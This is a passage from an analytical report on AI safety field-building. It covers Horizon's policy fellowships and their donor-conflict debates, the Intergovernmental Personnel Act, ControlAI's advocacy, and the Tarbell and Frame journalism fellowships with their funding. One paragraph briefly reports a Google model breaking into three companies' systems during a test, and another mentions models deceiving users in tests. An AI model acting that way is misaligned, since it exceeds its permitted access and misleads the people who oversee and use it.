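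From January to March, a Horizon fellow trains part-time and online, so she can keep her job. She learns how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, then spends a weekend in Washington meeting people who work in technology policy. In April and May she looks for a host. She chooses which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on her applications and helps her prepare for interviews. Most fellows get more than one offer, according to Horizon, and nearly all find a placement. She starts work in the summer. Horizon pays her, but the host decides what she does. After 12 months she may be able to renew for a second term.

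| Level | Typical experience | Yearly base pay, 2027 cohort | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months, at a think tank |
| Fellow | At least 3 years, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months |
| Senior fellow | At least 12 years, with extensive leadership | $190,000 or more | 12 months |

Fellows also receive $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. The engineer would therefore cost Horizon up to $153,000 in her first year, not counting the cost of selecting and training her.

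Pay was lower in 2023, at $105,000 for most fellows and $70,000 for juniors. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he didn't want salary to keep people away, but paying too much would attract people who would later refuse a government salary. Horizon created the senior level for the 2027 cohort to fill posts such as adviser to a senior decision-maker.

Someone who isn't ready for a full-time placement can apply to Horizon's Career Accelerator, a nine-month online programme. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, participants get a mentor, help with applications, introductions to employers and a possible grant of up to $100,000. The grants can cover an unpaid internship or the months between careers, which addresses one problem that career changers such as Marais described. Horizon had committed about $400,000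 in grants across its first two cohorts of more than 60 people, an average of less than $7,000 per participant.

Horizon also runs a faster scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for people who already have government or policy experience. Similarly, TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science fund technical fellows in Congress, and Talos prepares people for policy work in Brussels. Fellowships at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) are closer to policy research.

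### How many fellows stay in policy?

In a January 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing another 35, its largest cohort so far. It also claimed to have placed more than 100 experts through the fellowship, a figure that probably includes some of the 35.

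Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs after the fellowship. Earlier, when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's undated assessment, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors, interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service. But Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

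Horizon's high placement rate, like that of MATS, partly reflects who the programme admits. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon had to select people willing to work for public-sector pay in the long run. "Policy and government" includes think tanks, so the 90% placement rate doesn't show how many alumni became public officials. It also doesn't show how long they stayed.

If 90% of fellows stay in policy and 50% would have entered it anyway, the formula for added careers gives 40 added careers per hundred fellows. At about $150,000 for a one-year placement, each added career costs $375,000. If 75% would have entered anyway, the cost rises to $1 million. These baselines are as hypothetical as the ones for MATS, and the calculation excludes the value of the work fellows do during the year. For Horizon, that work may be much of the benefit, because a congressional office gets a full-time technical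 adviser it could not otherwise have afforded.

According to Horizon's job advert, the biggest obstacle to expanding the fellowship was a shortage of staff at Horizon. The advertised role involved running applications, training, mentoring and placements, and paid $90,000 to $110,000 or more a year. Horizon expected competitive candidates to have only a year or two of work experience and did not ask for a background in AI. If Horizon is right about the obstacle, one well-organised generalist could allow several more engineers and scientists to enter government each year.

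### Citizenship, clearance and location

Policy jobs exclude more people than research jobs do. All Horizon fellows must have the right to work in the United States and be willing to live near Washington during their placement, according to a notice on Rutgers University's careers site. The Career Accelerator is online but can't sponsor visas either. Horizon makes exceptions for outstanding international applicants on paths that need no sponsorship, such as graduate school or remote research. It does sponsor visas for its own employees.

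Most jobs in the US executive branch require citizenship, and work with classified information also requires a security clearance, which can take many months. A foreign engineer with a green card may therefore have more options at think tanks than at agencies. Rules like these restrict movement between countries much more in policy than in research. A German researcher can join a laboratory in London or Berkeley if she gets a visa, but her best route into government is probably in Berlin or Brussels.

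Location also affects who can take part early in a career. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks. Internships in Congress often pay little in an expensive city, which gives students from wealthy families an advantage. The Accelerator's grants reduce that advantage, but Horizon decides case by case who receives them.

### Where the demand comes from

Governments have trouble recruiting people who understand AI. They pay less than technology companies, and applicants find their hiring procedures slow and hard to follow. Founders Pledge notes that fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government. Politicians in both US parties admit the problem. Republican senator Ted Cruz, for example, has said that Congress doesn't know what it is doing on AI.

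New laws are creating more AI policy work. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that the European Commission could now inspect general-purpose AI models, block them from the EU market and fine their providers. To use those powers well, the Commission needs people who can judge whether a company's tests are adequate and lawyers who can defend its decisions in court. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July that Illinois would require audits under its frontier AI law from 2028. Required audits also create jobs outside government for the people who conduct them.

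Few people do such work yet. McAleese estimates that there are about 50 people each at the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute. If these figures are roughly right, adding 20 experienced people to either body would be a large change, whereas 20 more technical researchers would hardly change the worldwide total.

Zwetsloot doesn't think fellowships can meet this demand for long. He would prefer governments to have permanent experts, partly so that company lobbyists can't overwhelm them, and has said he hopes programmes like Horizon's will become unnecessary. Until then, someone other than the government has to pay for the experts, and critics object to the current funders.

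### Do donor-paid staff have a conflict of interest?

When Politico investigated Horizon in 2023, more than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI, while Blumenthal was promoting a plan to license advanced AI.

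The money came largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, the main funders of Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and a senior Coefficient Giving staff member sat on Anthropic's board. Coefficient Giving had also granted $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. By that standard, Horizon's AI fellows in Congress had a conflict of interest.

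The financial version of the charge depends on whether the policies would have made the donor richer. Critics such as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licensing to protect OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could meet the requirements. A spokesman for Coefficient Giving replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden exactly those companies and not smaller ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it as "picking winners". It was therefore unclear whether licensing would increase the value of Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic.

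Moskovitz promised in 2023 to give any profit from Anthropic to charity, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then worth about $500 million according to press reports, into his charitable foundation. This removes most of the personal gain, but an indirect interest remains because the foundation has more to spend when Anthropic does well.

A donor's beliefs can matter even if he doesn't stand to make money. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written a White House document on AI rights, feared that Horizon's network would draw attention to speculative disasters and away from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress might pass only one major AI law before losing interest, so focusing on the wrong dangers would waste that chance. A spokesman for RAND, which also had large grants from Coefficient Giving, replied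 that analysts could discuss both kinds of risk at once. Analysts can, but that doesn't answer the concern about Congress's limited attention.

Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't select people for their views on long-term risk, and refuses money from anyone who wants to influence a particular policy. Some evidence supports this. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that by 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The newspaper, which was critical of Horizon, also noted that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI and against heavy regulation.

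Other evidence is less reassuring. A Coefficient Giving document last updated in August 2022 mentioned candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. That language was no longer on Horizon's fellowship page when Politico looked. Selection can also happen without a test of beliefs, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to hear of the programme and apply. Recruiting "experts in AI" through the field's own networks will also tend to find such people.

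Horizon's funding was also more concentrated than its description of many donors might suggest. In 2023, Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave it $11.8 million, enough to cover more than four years of spending at the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Zwetsloot didn't tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from its first funder.

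Congressional offices told Politico that senators and permanent staff made the decisions. Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Supervision makes it harder for a fellow to push through a policy unnoticed, but it protects an office less when nobody else there understands the subject. A fellow hired for technical knowledge will often be the one explaining the options.

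David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. In *Fortune*, Lazzaro (2023) described Coefficient Giving as wielding its influence "covertly", which seems too strong because Politico took many of the fellows' placements from Horizon's own website. But a lobbyist or constituent who meets a Senate aide is unlikely to look there first. Each congressional office could list its outside-funded staff, who pays them and that funder's main donors. This would cost very little and would not require settling whose view of AI is right.

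Stretton's stricter rule would be harder to apply. Almost any organisation willing to pay for an AI fellow has some interest in AI policy, so the rule might leave most offices with no technical adviser. Those offices would depend more on lobbyists, whose employers also have interests. Congress could avoid the problem by hiring its own experts, as Zwetsloot recommends, but it would have to fund them.

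### Which offices does the Intergovernmental Personnel Act cover?

The text of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act doesn't support reports by Politico and the Washington Examiner that Horizon's placements in Congress were made under it. The Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, local governments and some nonprofits. The definitions in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, an official edition of the US Code, cover executive agencies, military departments, the courts and certain legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not the offices of senators and representatives or congressional committees.

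The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not obviously similar to the Library of Congress. Fellows in members' offices therefore probably serve under each chamber's own rules, and anyone who wants to restrict them would have to look at those rules.

The Act limits how executive agencies can use borrowed staff, though press coverage seldom mentions this. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* explains that an assignment can last two years, with an extension of up to two more. The agency and the home organisation decide who pays. Borrowed staff can lead projects but can't formally appraise or discipline federal employees. They must also follow federal ethics laws, one of which bars them from working on any matter in which they, their immediate family or an organisation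 they are connected with has a financial interest.

That ban applies most clearly to a fellow on loan from an AI company. The case of a fellow on loan from Horizon is harder to judge, because Horizon doesn't sell AI. Critics worry about the interest of Horizon's donor, but the ethics rule, as OPM summarises it, mentions only organisations with which the employee is connected. A fellow could therefore obey the law and still be in the position that Stretton objects to.

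The Act also doesn't fit Horizon's purpose well. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to the people they borrow, and not to use the programme to help people change careers. Horizon aims to launch careers in public service, and some fellows, including one at the Bureau of Industry and Security, received offers to stay in government. A fellow may still be able to apply for an advertised job like anyone else. OPM also requires borrowed staff to have spent at least 90 days in a career position at their home organisation. Since Horizon starts paying full salaries when placements begin, it may use a different arrangement for some fellows.

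In one well-documented case under the Act, taxpayers rather than a donor covered the salary, and Horizon was not involved. In 2021, Matheny, CSET's founding director, was working in the Biden White House and brought in Benjamin Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner found through a freedom of information request that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed it every month. CSET itself, however, had received $97 million from Coefficient Giving between 2019 and 2021.

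In 2024 Cruz wrote to federal agencies about such arrangements and accused large AI companies of using them to shape policy from inside. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethical rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner itself acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, so shared opinions don't show that a donor gave instructions.

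### Has a fellow changed a policy?

People who argue over Horizon assume that its fellows have influence. Showing that a fellow changed a policy would require knowing what the fellow proposed, whether the proposal survived into the final rule, and whether the office would have done the same thing without the fellow. Very few cases have anything close to this evidence.

In August 2025 Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying the most advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office, and while the fellow was there the office also wrote letters with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, about the chip maker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow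 had helped shape the bill.

The bill's timing and subject hint that the fellow influenced it, but nobody has shown that the fellow worked on it. Banks also had other reasons to introduce it. Many politicians who worry about China's military support chip controls, whether or not they care about catastrophic risk from AI, and Warren's involvement shows that the concern crossed party lines. The office may have taken a Horizon fellow because it was already interested in chips, in which case that interest would explain both the fellow and the bill.

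Horizon's own profiles of its fellows come a little closer to showing what fellows change. One fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work "supporting export controls", and the fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security researched how such controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. These profiles show what the two worked on, but not which decisions changed as a result. The AI fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on policy connected with the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that funds chip factories and research, and later got a permanent job there. Zwetsloot's clearest example of practical help is a fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services who helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks, which was unrelated to AI.

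Buchanan's case is stronger, because the news site Semafor named him as one of the main architects of the Biden administration's chip restrictions. But he was an established expert in a senior White House post, so his influence is weak evidence of what a first-time fellow in a Senate office can do. Such a success can also be fragile, since the Trump administration rescinded one of the rules.

Horizon can more safely publish placement rates than stories about what its fellows achieve. Donors want to know about those achievements, but a story about a fellow who got a clause into a law would support the charge that donors are buying influence.

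Most fellows receive several offers, so for every office that gets a fellow, there is probably another that wanted the same person and was turned down. A better test would compare these two groups over the next two years. Researchers could count the AI bills and amendments each office introduces and ask independent experts to grade their technical quality without knowing which offices had fellows. Horizon's account would look right if offices with fellows wrote better bills but not more bills about catastrophic risk, while the critics' account would look right if those offices moved towards the priorities of Horizon's donors.

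Fellows may choose the offices that are most active on AI, so researchers making this comparison would need to adjust for each office's earlier work on AI. With only 15 congressional placements by 2025, they would also have to combine several cohorts. Even so, the comparison would be better evidence than anything either side has offered.

### ControlAI and direct advocacy

Advocates can pursue a policy openly because nobody expects them to be neutral. ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, briefed British parliamentarians. Its three-person team persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to publicly support AI safety measures. The work required no security clearance or government job.

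A hundred supporters is a good result for so small a team, but it is less than a tenth of the members of the two houses of Parliament. Declaring support in public is also much easier for a politician than voting against their own party. By mid-2026 the British government's planned AI bill had still not moved forward, so there was no AI law for which ControlAI could claim credit. The briefings may have made a future law more likely, since ministers find it easier to act when they know that members of other parties will back them.

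The campaigners also face much larger opponents. By one count, AI companies and their allies had more than 530 ministerial-level meetings in the UK and outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. In the United States, a study of nearly 1,800 policy questions found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on government policy, while organised groups and elites had much more. This finding supports ControlAI's choice to approach legislators directly, but it also suggests that the side with more meetings will usually have the advantage.

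Votes can matter more once an issue becomes prominent. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal Britain's Online Safety Act, which makes internet platforms responsible for harmful content. Parliament debated the petition and rejected it, and the government has since tightened the law. All the main parties supported protecting children when the Act passed, and politicians would have found it hard to explain a vote against it.

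Advocates still need people who can write a workable law. Critics of one recent British AI bill thought its definitions were loose and emotive and its drafters didn't understand how regulation works in practice. A campaign that wins over a hundred legislators could still fail at the drafting stage if none of them employs an aide who can turn a general promise into a clause a regulator can enforce.

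## What do journalists and other communicators contribute?

Legislators and voters rarely read research papers or company safety reports, so they learn most of what they know about AI from journalists and, increasingly, from people who make videos and podcasts. These communicators can help reduce risk by reporting what companies have not disclosed, explaining technical findings, and influencing which problems the public and politicians pay attention to.

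Many newsrooms can't afford much of this work, and donors who worry about AI have begun to pay for it. OpenAI and other critics object to this arrangement. Their objection is weakest when reporters reveal facts, because anyone can check a reported fact regardless of who paid the reporter. It is harder to judge whether a newspaper should have covered a different subject.

### Disclosing what companies have not said

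In September 2026, Google confirmed that one of its models had entered three companies' systems during a test, after The Wall Street Journal reported on it, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Google might have published an account later anyway, so the Journal may only have made the news public sooner. Even a few weeks can matter, because other developers who run similar tests can check their own safeguards earlier.

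Disclosure matters more where companies regulate themselves. Many AI companies have published rules for handling dangerous models, but voluntary rules have little force if outsiders don't learn when a company breaks them. Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that funds reporting on AI, made this argument to donors in 2025. It added that most newsrooms can't spare the time and money needed to investigate AI companies and their lobbying.

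A disclosure rarely changes a law unless someone is ready to use it. In 2018, journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The scandal angered people at a time when Californian campaigners were already promoting a public vote on a strict privacy law. State legislators faced a deadline to keep that law off the ballot, so they passed a less strict version in a week. About twenty states have since copied it.

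### Explaining technical findings

When a company or laboratory reports that an AI model deceived its users, readers need to know whether this happened in ordinary use or in a test designed to elicit deception. Reporters can explain the difference if they have read the research, but otherwise they may exaggerate or dismiss the finding.

Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research after MATS, has dealt with several journalists trained by Tarbell. He wrote that they were often less experienced than their colleagues but had read the paper before they called, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist. He is well placed to notice mistakes about his own research, but he isn't a neutral judge, since these reporters write about his organisation and he was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time.

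Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, includes a 2025 review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He noted that there was already a lot of technology reporting, with more every day, and he wasn't sure that aspiring AI reporters needed fellowships. He still thought that journalism needed to improve and that Tarbell could use more money. His doubt is mainly about the quantity of coverage, while Hobbhahn's praise is about its accuracy.

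### How the Tarbell Fellowship works

The Tarbell Fellowship lasts about a year and has three stages. In the 2027–28 schedule given in Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, fellows study AI and journalism full time online from 7 June to 6 August 2027, with guest lectures and graded assignments. They then spend a week together at a summit with speakers and workshops. From September to May they work as reporters in a newsroom, which can keep them for another year. Earlier cohorts followed almost the same plan, with ten weeks of training, a week-long summit in the San Francisco Bay Area and nine months in a newsroom.

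Selection takes about six months. Applications close on 22 November 2026, and candidates then do a work test, an interview with Tarbell and interviews with newsrooms before Tarbell names the fellows in late March. The newsrooms therefore have a say in who becomes a reporter. The partner newsrooms are in seven cities in the United States, Britain and Hong Kong. Visa sponsorship is uncommon, so the programme largely excludes people who can't already work in one of those places.

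Tarbell has raised its pay quickly and changed how it describes the people it wants. The table draws on its current page and two earlier announcements, *Tarbell Fellowship 2025* and *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*.

| Fellowship year | Pay for most fellows | Pay for senior fellows | Whom the announcement describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | Up to $50,000 | None listed | People "concerned about the potential risks" of advanced AI |
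| 2026–27 | $60,000–$80,000 | $90,000–$110,000 | People "thinking deeply about the implications" of advanced AI |
| 2027–28 | $75,000–$120,000 | $115,000–$135,000 | Journalists and experts "interested in covering" AI |

Higher pay should help Tarbell recruit people who already have a career. Senior fellows now need at least seven years' experience, up from five.

### What Tarbell has produced

By September 2025, Tarbell had supported more than 50 journalists since its launch in 2022. This support included 25 newsroom placements, small grants for more than 25 reporting projects, and residencies for three senior writers. Fellows had worked at outlets including Bloomberg, The Guardian, Time and the South China Morning Post.

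The stories cover a wider range of subjects than Tarbell's donors might suggest. Tarbell's examples include an investigation of the defence company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, a series in MIT Technology Review on AI's energy use, and an article in Le Monde on how to test whether AI models are safe. Only the article on testing deals directly with the dangers that most AI safety organisations work on.

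Tarbell said that 42% of its full-time fellowship alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Others were freelancing, had extended their placements with Tarbell funding, or had left journalism. The 42% counts alumni in these jobs whatever subject they now cover, so it doesn't measure how many still report on AI. It is also based on a small number of people. Sixteen fellows had only just started their placements, and five alumni out of 12 would give 42%.

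Even so, 42% is far below the 80% that MATS reports for AI safety work or the 90% that Horizon reports for policy. Part of the gap arises because Tarbell doesn't count freelancers. Part of it probably reflects the job market, because newspapers are cutting staff while AI safety organisations are hiring. Some fellows do get permanent posts with their hosts. Understanding AI's owner, for example, told subscribers in *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* that their money now paid Kai Williams, whose work at the newsletter Tarbell had previously funded.

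As with Horizon, much of the benefit may come during the placement itself. Tarbell planned to have 20 fellows in 2026. At nine months each, they would provide a total of 15 years of full-time reporting. But some of that reporting may replace work that newsrooms would otherwise have paid for. NBC News took on a fellow in September 2025 and announced large layoffs the following month. If a fellow fills in for a reporter who was laid off, the public gets little extra coverage.

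Tarbell is now moving from individual reporters to whole newsrooms. In 2025 it planned to spend $500,000 testing grants to institutions. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that it aimed to give away at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The first $250,000 went to a reporting team at NPR, the American public broadcaster. Another $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. Newton's newsletter, Platformer, was listed as a host for the 2025 fellowship.

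### The Frame Fellowship and independent creators

The grant to *Machine Gods* was a departure for Tarbell, which had concentrated on written journalism at established outlets. It had done so partly because people who distrust a newspaper's opinions usually still believe it when it reports that an event happened. They may not trust a fact as much if it first appears in a YouTube video. But many people who watch videos about AI never read a newspaper's technology section.

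Akshyae Singh launched the Frame Fellowship as an eight-week incubator for people who make videos and posts about AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. It is much shorter than Tarbell's programme and doesn't place anyone in a newsroom.

The bigger difference is that Frame fellows can argue openly for a cause, while a Tarbell fellow works under an editor who decides what to publish and whose newsroom usually has rules against campaigning. Michaël Trazzi, a Frame fellow, organised a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 against the race to build more powerful AI. This freedom makes Frame closer to advocacy than to journalism, and viewers have less reason to feel misled when they learn that a creator wants to slow AI down.

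Creators also lack an editor to stop them from making a serious mistake. John Sherman, a former television producer who makes programmes about AI risk, became director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. The Center parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips spread of a podcast in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down. An organisation that sponsors independent creators takes on some of this risk.

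### Can a donor pay reporters without influencing the news?

The best-known complaint about Tarbell concerns a story that one of its fellows reported in October 2025. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, or legal demands for information, in OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits said the demands were far too broad and seemed meant to intimidate them.

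*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, also gave money to Tarbell. NBC then added a note about the connection. According to Tani, OpenAI was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself. The funding was a reason to read the story carefully, but not to doubt that the subpoenas existed.

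Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, replied that Tarbell keeps a strict firewall between its funding and what fellows write, and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. None of them would discuss the arrangement on the record. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions. Its spokeswoman, Naina Bajekal, was previously executive editor of Time, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows.

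Tani, Semafor's media editor, credited Tarbell fellows with real scoops, including some that were positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But he thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view, particularly when so few people trust the media. Semafor had taken a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

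A second complaint concerned the whole 2025 cohort. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Other common topics included chatbots that might encourage self-harm, deepfakes, bias and data centres' electricity use. The newspaper saw these as angles popular with effective altruists, but acknowledged a handful of positive stories.

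The review did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may well write about the same things. It is also in tension with the criticism of Horizon. Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that the same donors would draw attention away from bias and misinformation, whereas the Examiner treated stories about those topics as a sign of the donors' influence. Both could be right about different programmes, but the fellows' output is poor evidence that Tarbell pushes its reporters towards stories about extinction.

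### What an editorial firewall leaves open

An editorial firewall can stop a donor from ordering, changing or killing a story, but it doesn't affect who becomes a reporter or which subjects are assigned one. If a donor pays for a reporter to cover AI companies and nobody pays for one to cover hospitals, the newspaper will publish more about AI even if the donor never speaks to an editor.

According to the Examiner, Tarbell states on its website that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But in its 2025 announcement, Tarbell described ideal applicants as concerned about AI's potential risks, and said that people who want to reduce those risks had neglected journalism as a career. Later announcements dropped the reference to concern. This made the official criteria more neutral, but it doesn't show whether the applicant pool also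 changed. The same question applies to Horizon's early recruitment material.

The institutional grants affect the choice of subjects more directly. Tarbell's priorities include accountability reporting on the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI incidents, China, and AI's effect on jobs. They also include AI's potential to transform society, so the list doesn't rule out positive coverage. Roush reported that recipients keep full editorial control. But an editor who wants the money has a reason to propose a team on one of those subjects.

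Tarbell's income is also concentrated. The Manifund database lists almost $26 million in grants to it from 2022 to September 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of that, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied 8%. The Future of Life Institute, the donor in OpenAI's complaint, gave $150,000, or about 0.6%.

OpenAI therefore objected to one of the smaller interests. Tallinn invested early in Anthropic, and Dustin Moskovitz, a main funder of Coefficient Giving, also invested. So most of Tarbell's funding comes from people with ties to one AI company, while its fellows report on that company's competitors. Nobody has shown that this affected a story, and fellows have criticised Anthropic too. But the NBC article was about Anthropic's main rival, and readers could learn little about where most of the fellow's funding came from in a note that mentioned only the Future of Life Institute.

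AI companies also pay for journalism. In July, Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give the American Journalism Project, which funds local news, another $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, over two years. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would also work with journalism schools at the City University of New York and Northwestern University. An OpenAI executive described its partnerships with local news as part of the company's mission, not a commercial necessity. These newsrooms may rarely investigate OpenAI, but the company has a more direct interest than most philanthropists in how the press covers AI.

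Disclosure is a more practical safeguard than refusing money from everyone with a stake in AI, which might leave editors without specialist reporters. Transformer, an online publication about AI, belongs to Tarbell and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. In its *Editorial standards and ethics*, for example, it promises to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. Its staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover or in AI-related funds, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company can't cover that company. Staff don't have to disclose friendships, which leaves a gap in a field where many people know one another.

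Host newsrooms could also put a standard line under every article by a fellow, naming Tarbell and its main donors. NBC added its note only after the subject of the story complained, and a note added later looks like an admission rather than routine openness.

Tarbell has sometimes been strict about its own funding. In September 2026 it returned the $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, which runs a site for donating to projects as well as the database. Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The sum was only about 0.1% of what Tarbell had received, and it would be far harder to turn down the donor that provides 89% of its funding.

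### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the AI safety field often say that talk of human extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried participants were about different risks.

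Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. So the simplest version of the distraction argument, that people have a fixed amount of worry and fearing extinction leaves less for other harms, looks wrong.

The experiments averaged 3,600 participants each, so the lack of a detected distraction effect is fairly informative. With about 1,000 people in a group, an experiment would usually detect a fall in concern of about an eighth of a standard deviation, enough to move roughly five people in a hundred from above the middle of the scale to below it. Any one experiment could have missed a smaller effect.

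But people in an experiment don't have to choose which risks to worry about, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has time for only a few bills. Months of coverage may also affect people differently than a few headlines do. The experiments therefore can't settle Venkatasubramanian's concern that Congress might pass a single major AI law and aim it at the wrong dangers.

Worrying about a harm also doesn't always lead people to act on it. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research organisation that studies protest, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Each participant read about one of several AI harms, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act on it. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all the harms. More than a quarter of participants then signed a real petition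 for AI regulation.

The two studies suggest that reporters can cover existential risk without making readers indifferent to bias or job losses, but that campaigners who want signatures will do better with more immediate harms. The trial covered only Britain, and environmental harm may have come top partly because people already know how to protest against it.

### Has the field neglected the public?

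Transformer's 2026 essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field deliberately kept its distance from ordinary people and should stop. For years its members preferred to persuade researchers, executives and officials in private. They had some reason to fear that publicity could start a race to build advanced AI, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned a wide audience about the technology's dangers but also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

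The essay argues that staying quiet no longer works. AI companies and investors now spend heavily on politics, and Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI rules, reported raising more than $75 million. Many voters dislike AI, but the movement hasn't organised them. The San Francisco protest that Trazzi arranged drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. By contrast, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states oppose data centres, mostly over water, noise and electricity bills.

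Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI and that the groups that take part will shape the result. He and Sherman want the field to start with what already worries people, such as their jobs, children and local data centres, then connect those worries to the loss of human control. The essay also suggests that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman, and police arrested a man who had written online about AI's threat to humanity. The essay cites the climate movement, which grew very large without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This single analogy is weak evidence, since a bigger movement also reaches more people who might turn violent.

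British history offers some support for starting with a concrete harm. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material Instagram had recommended to her. Press coverage focused first on what children saw online, then on how companies designed their platforms. The Online Safety Act that followed covered much more than the harm that had prompted it. Campaigners hope for a similar progression in AI, from chatbots that harm children to the broader question of whether developers can control what they build. That step is larger in AI, though, because rules that protect children from chatbots may do nothing to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

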